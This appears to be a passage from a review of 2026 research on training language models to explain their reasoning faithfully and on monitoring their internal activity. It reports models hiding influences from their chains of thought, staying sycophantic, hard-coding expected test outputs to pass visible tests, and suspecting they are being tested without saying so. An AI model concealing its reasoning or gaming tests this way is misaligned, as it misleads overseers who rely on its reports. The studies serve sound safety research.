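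Anthropic's results persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues agree that documents help when later training supports them. They caution that their setting is artificial and may not match what AI companies do.

In conversation, the model trained on the 164 conflicting examples could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before that training. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing, sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its chain of thought and then picked the more profitable ship.

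## Training models to explain themselves faithfully

A model that quotes a charter and then breaks it has learned what to write without learning to act on it. Any training that rewards explanations risks this, because the reward usually depends only on the text. Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to defer to a professor quoted in the prompt, so a judge lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought cites the professor. The model can earn the full reward either by working out the answer itself or by copying the professor's answer and writing a derivation that arrives there. If the professor is usually right, copying may be easier to learn.

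Explanations become worse evidence as a result. An interpreter can now learn very little from a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor, and a calibrator that treated such mentions as a warning stops working. A person who can check the derivation is less affected. Researchers have observed that optimising a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing.

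A reward for faithfulness therefore has to depend on something besides the explanation, such as the model's answers to other questions or the values inside it.

### Making descriptions and behaviour agree

Ordinary training scores each response on its own, so it cannot express this goal, according to Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. A model that praises an essay more when the user claims to like it may write two reviews that both look reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares them. Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that scores related responses together:

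maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here L is the ordinary objective, y₁ and y₂ are the responses to inputs x₁ and x₂, and λ is a weight. The function φ is 0 if the responses fit together and −1 if they don't. Without L, a model could satisfy φ by giving the same answer to every input. Pres and colleagues call this fit between responses self-consistency. It concerns several responses, whereas a single explanation is consistent if the answer follows from it.

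One of the responses can describe the others. For example, a model might write that it would refuse one request but not another, and φ would compare this description with what the model does. Pres and colleagues want to use such comparisons to correct both descriptions and behaviour. They expect each kind of correction to help the other, because models that behave well are easier to explain, and being able to explain a model makes it easier to control.

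When the goal is to interpret a model, it matters whether training changes its explanations or its behavior. Suppose a model's diagnoses depend on a patient's age but its explanations never mention age. Training could add age to the explanations or make the diagnoses ignore age. Both would remove the mismatch, but the second changes the behavior that the explanations were meant to describe, and it may make the diagnoses worse.

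A model might also learn to pass the test without explaining itself faithfully, for example by citing every professor mentioned in a prompt, whether or not the professor's opinion affected its answer. Pres and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which consistency training made specially constructed models more sycophantic. The studies below differ in how well they rule out these outcomes.

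### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn simulatability into a training signal.

1. Add a cue to a question with two options, such as the user's opinion about the answer. The counterfactual input is the same question without the cue.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the chain of thought and answer for the version with the cue. Have it predict the answer to the version without the cue.
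4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model towards the chains that worked and away from those that failed. Repeat for up to six rounds.

The loss for one question is

−R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

where r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer that worked, r⁻ and y⁻ are those that failed, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R depends on whether the chain helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

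This reward doesn't discourage the model from using the cue. In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that their husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion but justified answering "no" by saying the offence was minor. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered "no". The model is as sycophantic as before, but readers can now see this from its explanation.

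Hase and Potts also guard against a model that attributes every answer to the cue. Their main score is the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A model that always cited the cue would score zero because the second rate would be zero. On SNLI's sentence pairs, training raised the detection rate from 12 to 87 percent, while the false alarm rate stayed below 3 percent. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the explanatory text.

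The table shows scores on MMLU exam questions. A persuading cue favours an option, and a dissuading cue, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect, counts against it.

| Model and cues | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new cues | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B, new cues | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B, persuading cues | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, dissuading cues | 53 | 57 |

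The models improved on cues that were absent from training, so they had not just memorised the training cues. In a smaller model, the improvement also carried over to three other datasets. But the failure on dissuading cues suggests that the models learned to report one type of influence rather than influences in general.

The method helped much less when another model wrote the counterfactual inputs, for instance by changing "most" to "least" in a question. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose about as much without the chain of thought, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its explanations were no more useful. This is the change in behaviour expected under the objection. To limit it, Hase and Potts mix the model's own answers to counterfactual inputs into the training data. They included 80 percent of these answers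 in the experiments with cues but only 20 percent here, which may be one reason the behaviour shifted. Neither training on cues nor training on the model-written inputs improved results on the other.

Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. With rewriting, the method reached a score of 78 percent in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours and lengthened the average chain from 137 to 187 words. Telling the model exactly how the test worked also helped, but for Qwen3-235B, training on cues beat the best prompt by 25 points.

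### Sending the answer through the chain of thought

A simulator can judge only what the text conveys, but a model's answer can also draw on the prompt in ways that bypass the chain of thought. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to prevent this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. For a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, they ask for three properties.

- **H(A | C) is low:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
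- **I(P; A | C) is near zero:** given the chain, the prompt contains no further information about the answer.
- **A depends causally on C:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain that omits a decisive hint violates the condition on I, because the prompt still contains something that helps to predict the answer.

Their methods leave the reward alone and change how the weights learn from it. The most successful one, CoT Gradient, lets the model write its chains and answers as usual. During the update, it replaces the calculation in each layer with

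Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) · sg(W) + b

where X holds the values entering the layer, W its weights and b a constant. The mask m is 1 at positions in the chain of thought and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The function sg returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant when training computes gradients. The output is therefore the ordinary XW + b, but only positions in the chain contribute directly to the change in W. Two other methods block the attention links from the answer to the prompt, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt so that the model learns to depend on it less.

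Jia and colleagues tested all four methods on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a small Gemma model followed wrong guesses more and more often and seldom mentioned them. Its accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent, as expected if it was copying the guesses. With each of the four methods, chains of thought contained the guess substantially more often. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

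A model could mention the guess without using the mention. To check, Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the prompt or in the chain and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved:

(K_C − K_P) / (K_C + K_P)

K_C is the shift from changing the chain, and K_P is the shift from changing the prompt. If K_C were 0.6 and K_P were 0.2, the score would be 0.5. Under ordinary training, the score fell further and further below zero. With CoT Gradient and the two attention methods, it stayed near or above zero, so the mentions did affect the answers. But a score near zero means that the prompt still had about as much direct influence as the chain.

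In a second experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With every training method, they passed almost all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never mentioned the table. Three of the four methods made it do so much more often, though none of them stopped the cheating.

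A third experiment gives the best evidence that a model learned more than the test. Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems without any hints, and Jia and colleagues then added wrong hints. The model followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. As ordinary training went on, the model's chains of thought became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgements stayed stable, and by a looser measure about 90 percent of the chains reflected the hint.

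CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on these problems, and it needs no simulator or judge. Blocking attention takes more computing and memory, and the extra amount grows with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues could not use it in the third experiment. The largest model they trained had 12 billion weights, so it is not yet known whether the results hold for much larger ones.

A chain of thought can carry information in a form that people misread. Jia and colleagues partly address this by testing whether a separate model can predict the answer from the chain, which would expose a code that only the original model could use. Their other measures are less well supported, because they validated them by comparing only two models, and one measure ranked the two in the wrong order.

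### Training on the tests of faithfulness

Another approach is to use existing faithfulness tests as the training objective. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) compares two types. Contextual tests change the text, for example by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting a mistake. Parametric tests edit the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step, then check whether its answer changes. If the answer changes for two steps out of five, the parametric score is 0.4.

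Their method, FaithMATE, samples several chains for each question and scores them with one test. It then trains the model either on the highest-scoring chain or to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one. The team measures the result with the other tests. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic.

Training on a contextual test improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the parametric score improved contextual scores in 47 of 55, so the two types of faithfulness seem to be related. Sun and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric because the benefit of contextual training depends heavily on the test. On OpenBookQA, training on the test that replaces the chain of thought with dots produced 83 percent of the parametric gain from training on the parametric score itself,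 while training on the test that inserts mistakes produced about a fifth. Parametric training was more dependable, improving scores on both the test that cuts the chain short and the test that replaces it with dots in all 11 setups.

They conclude that the parametric score is the better target, but the success rates are close, at 83 and 85 percent. The 85 percent figure leaves out one setup, with five comparisons, in which training only on the best chains did much worse than training on preferences. If all five had failed, that figure would be 78 percent. The gains are small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the type of training, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

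There is direct evidence that models can learn to do well on one test of faithfulness without improving on another. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 setups. A model scores well on the mistake test if its answer changes when its reasoning chain changes, and on the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. A model that reacts to any alteration will therefore do better on the mistake test and worse on the paraphrasing test. In one Llama model, combining the weight changes from training on two contextual tests raised the score on the test that cuts the chain short from 0.12 to 0.38, while the paraphrasing score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal of zero.

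Some gains have little to do with faithfulness. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but argued that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, it cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The new explanation is more consistent, but a model could still write it after choosing the answer. Sun and colleagues claim only that their experiments show which tests improve together, not that the tests are valid.

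Training raised accuracy by 6 to 8 percent on OpenBookQA and barely changed it on LogiQA. The main drawback is that the tests are too slow to run on new chains during training. The parametric test is also hard to apply to mathematics and code, because unlearning a number or an operator disrupts unrelated calculations.

### Training a copy to describe the original

These methods all train the model whose reasoning they are meant to reveal, so training can change the model's behaviour as well as its explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by keeping the model under study fixed and training a copy to describe it.

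The copy learns from measurements. If T(M, q) is the measured answer to a question q about the model M, training minimises

−E_q[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

The copy answers three types of question. The first is what a feature, meaning a direction in the model's internal values, represents. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the copy should write "city names". The second is how the output would change if internal values from a sentence about Rome replaced those from a sentence about Paris. The third is whether the answer would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint, which requires the copy to predict the result of a cue test.

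The table compares explainers of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column shows how closely their descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions, as rated by another model. The other columns show how well the descriptions predict Llama's activity, as a correlation multiplied by 100. These columns use whole internal states and differences between states, neither of which appeared in training.

| Explainer | New features | Whole states | Differences |
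|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

A model can explain itself better than a larger or unrelated model can explain it, especially when the material differs from the training data. But Llama 3 8B explained the model as well as a copy of it did, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. Part of the 70B model's disadvantage comes from having to convert between different formats of internal values. It scored only 63.9 on new features before the team trained the conversion step in advance. Li and colleagues report the same general advantage for the other two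 types of question.

The original stays fixed, so it cannot change to match its description. The copy's results on new features and states show that it did more than memorise. However, the copy describes the model as it was before this training, not the computations that produce its own descriptions. It also learns any errors in the measurements.

### Turning internal activity into text

Measurements are not always available. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about a model's internal values, but it too needs examples with answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement by using two copies of the model. One turns a list of internal values h into a text z, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the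 average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

According to Anthropic's summary of the method, nobody can check a description of a model's internal values directly, because nobody knows what the values encode. The method instead judges a description by how accurately the values can be reconstructed from it. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the values.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trains both on ordinary summaries, then penalises the writer for drifting too far from this starting point.

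The team also checks descriptions in other ways. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into internal values, and added the difference between them to the model's own values. The model then stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

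In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The descriptions can also be false. For a passage about a dynasty, they may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They also used the method to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. These signs appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones and became rarer when the team made the tests more realistic. This evidence is indirect because nobody can observe the suspicion itself.

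Simpler tools list concepts instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool of this kind that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

The model under study gets no reward for what these tools report, so training gives it no incentive to make its internal activity misleading. Rewarding the model when the tools' descriptions look harmless could bring back the conflict between teaching and interpreting.

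Tools like these are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because written reasoning may reveal less in the future.
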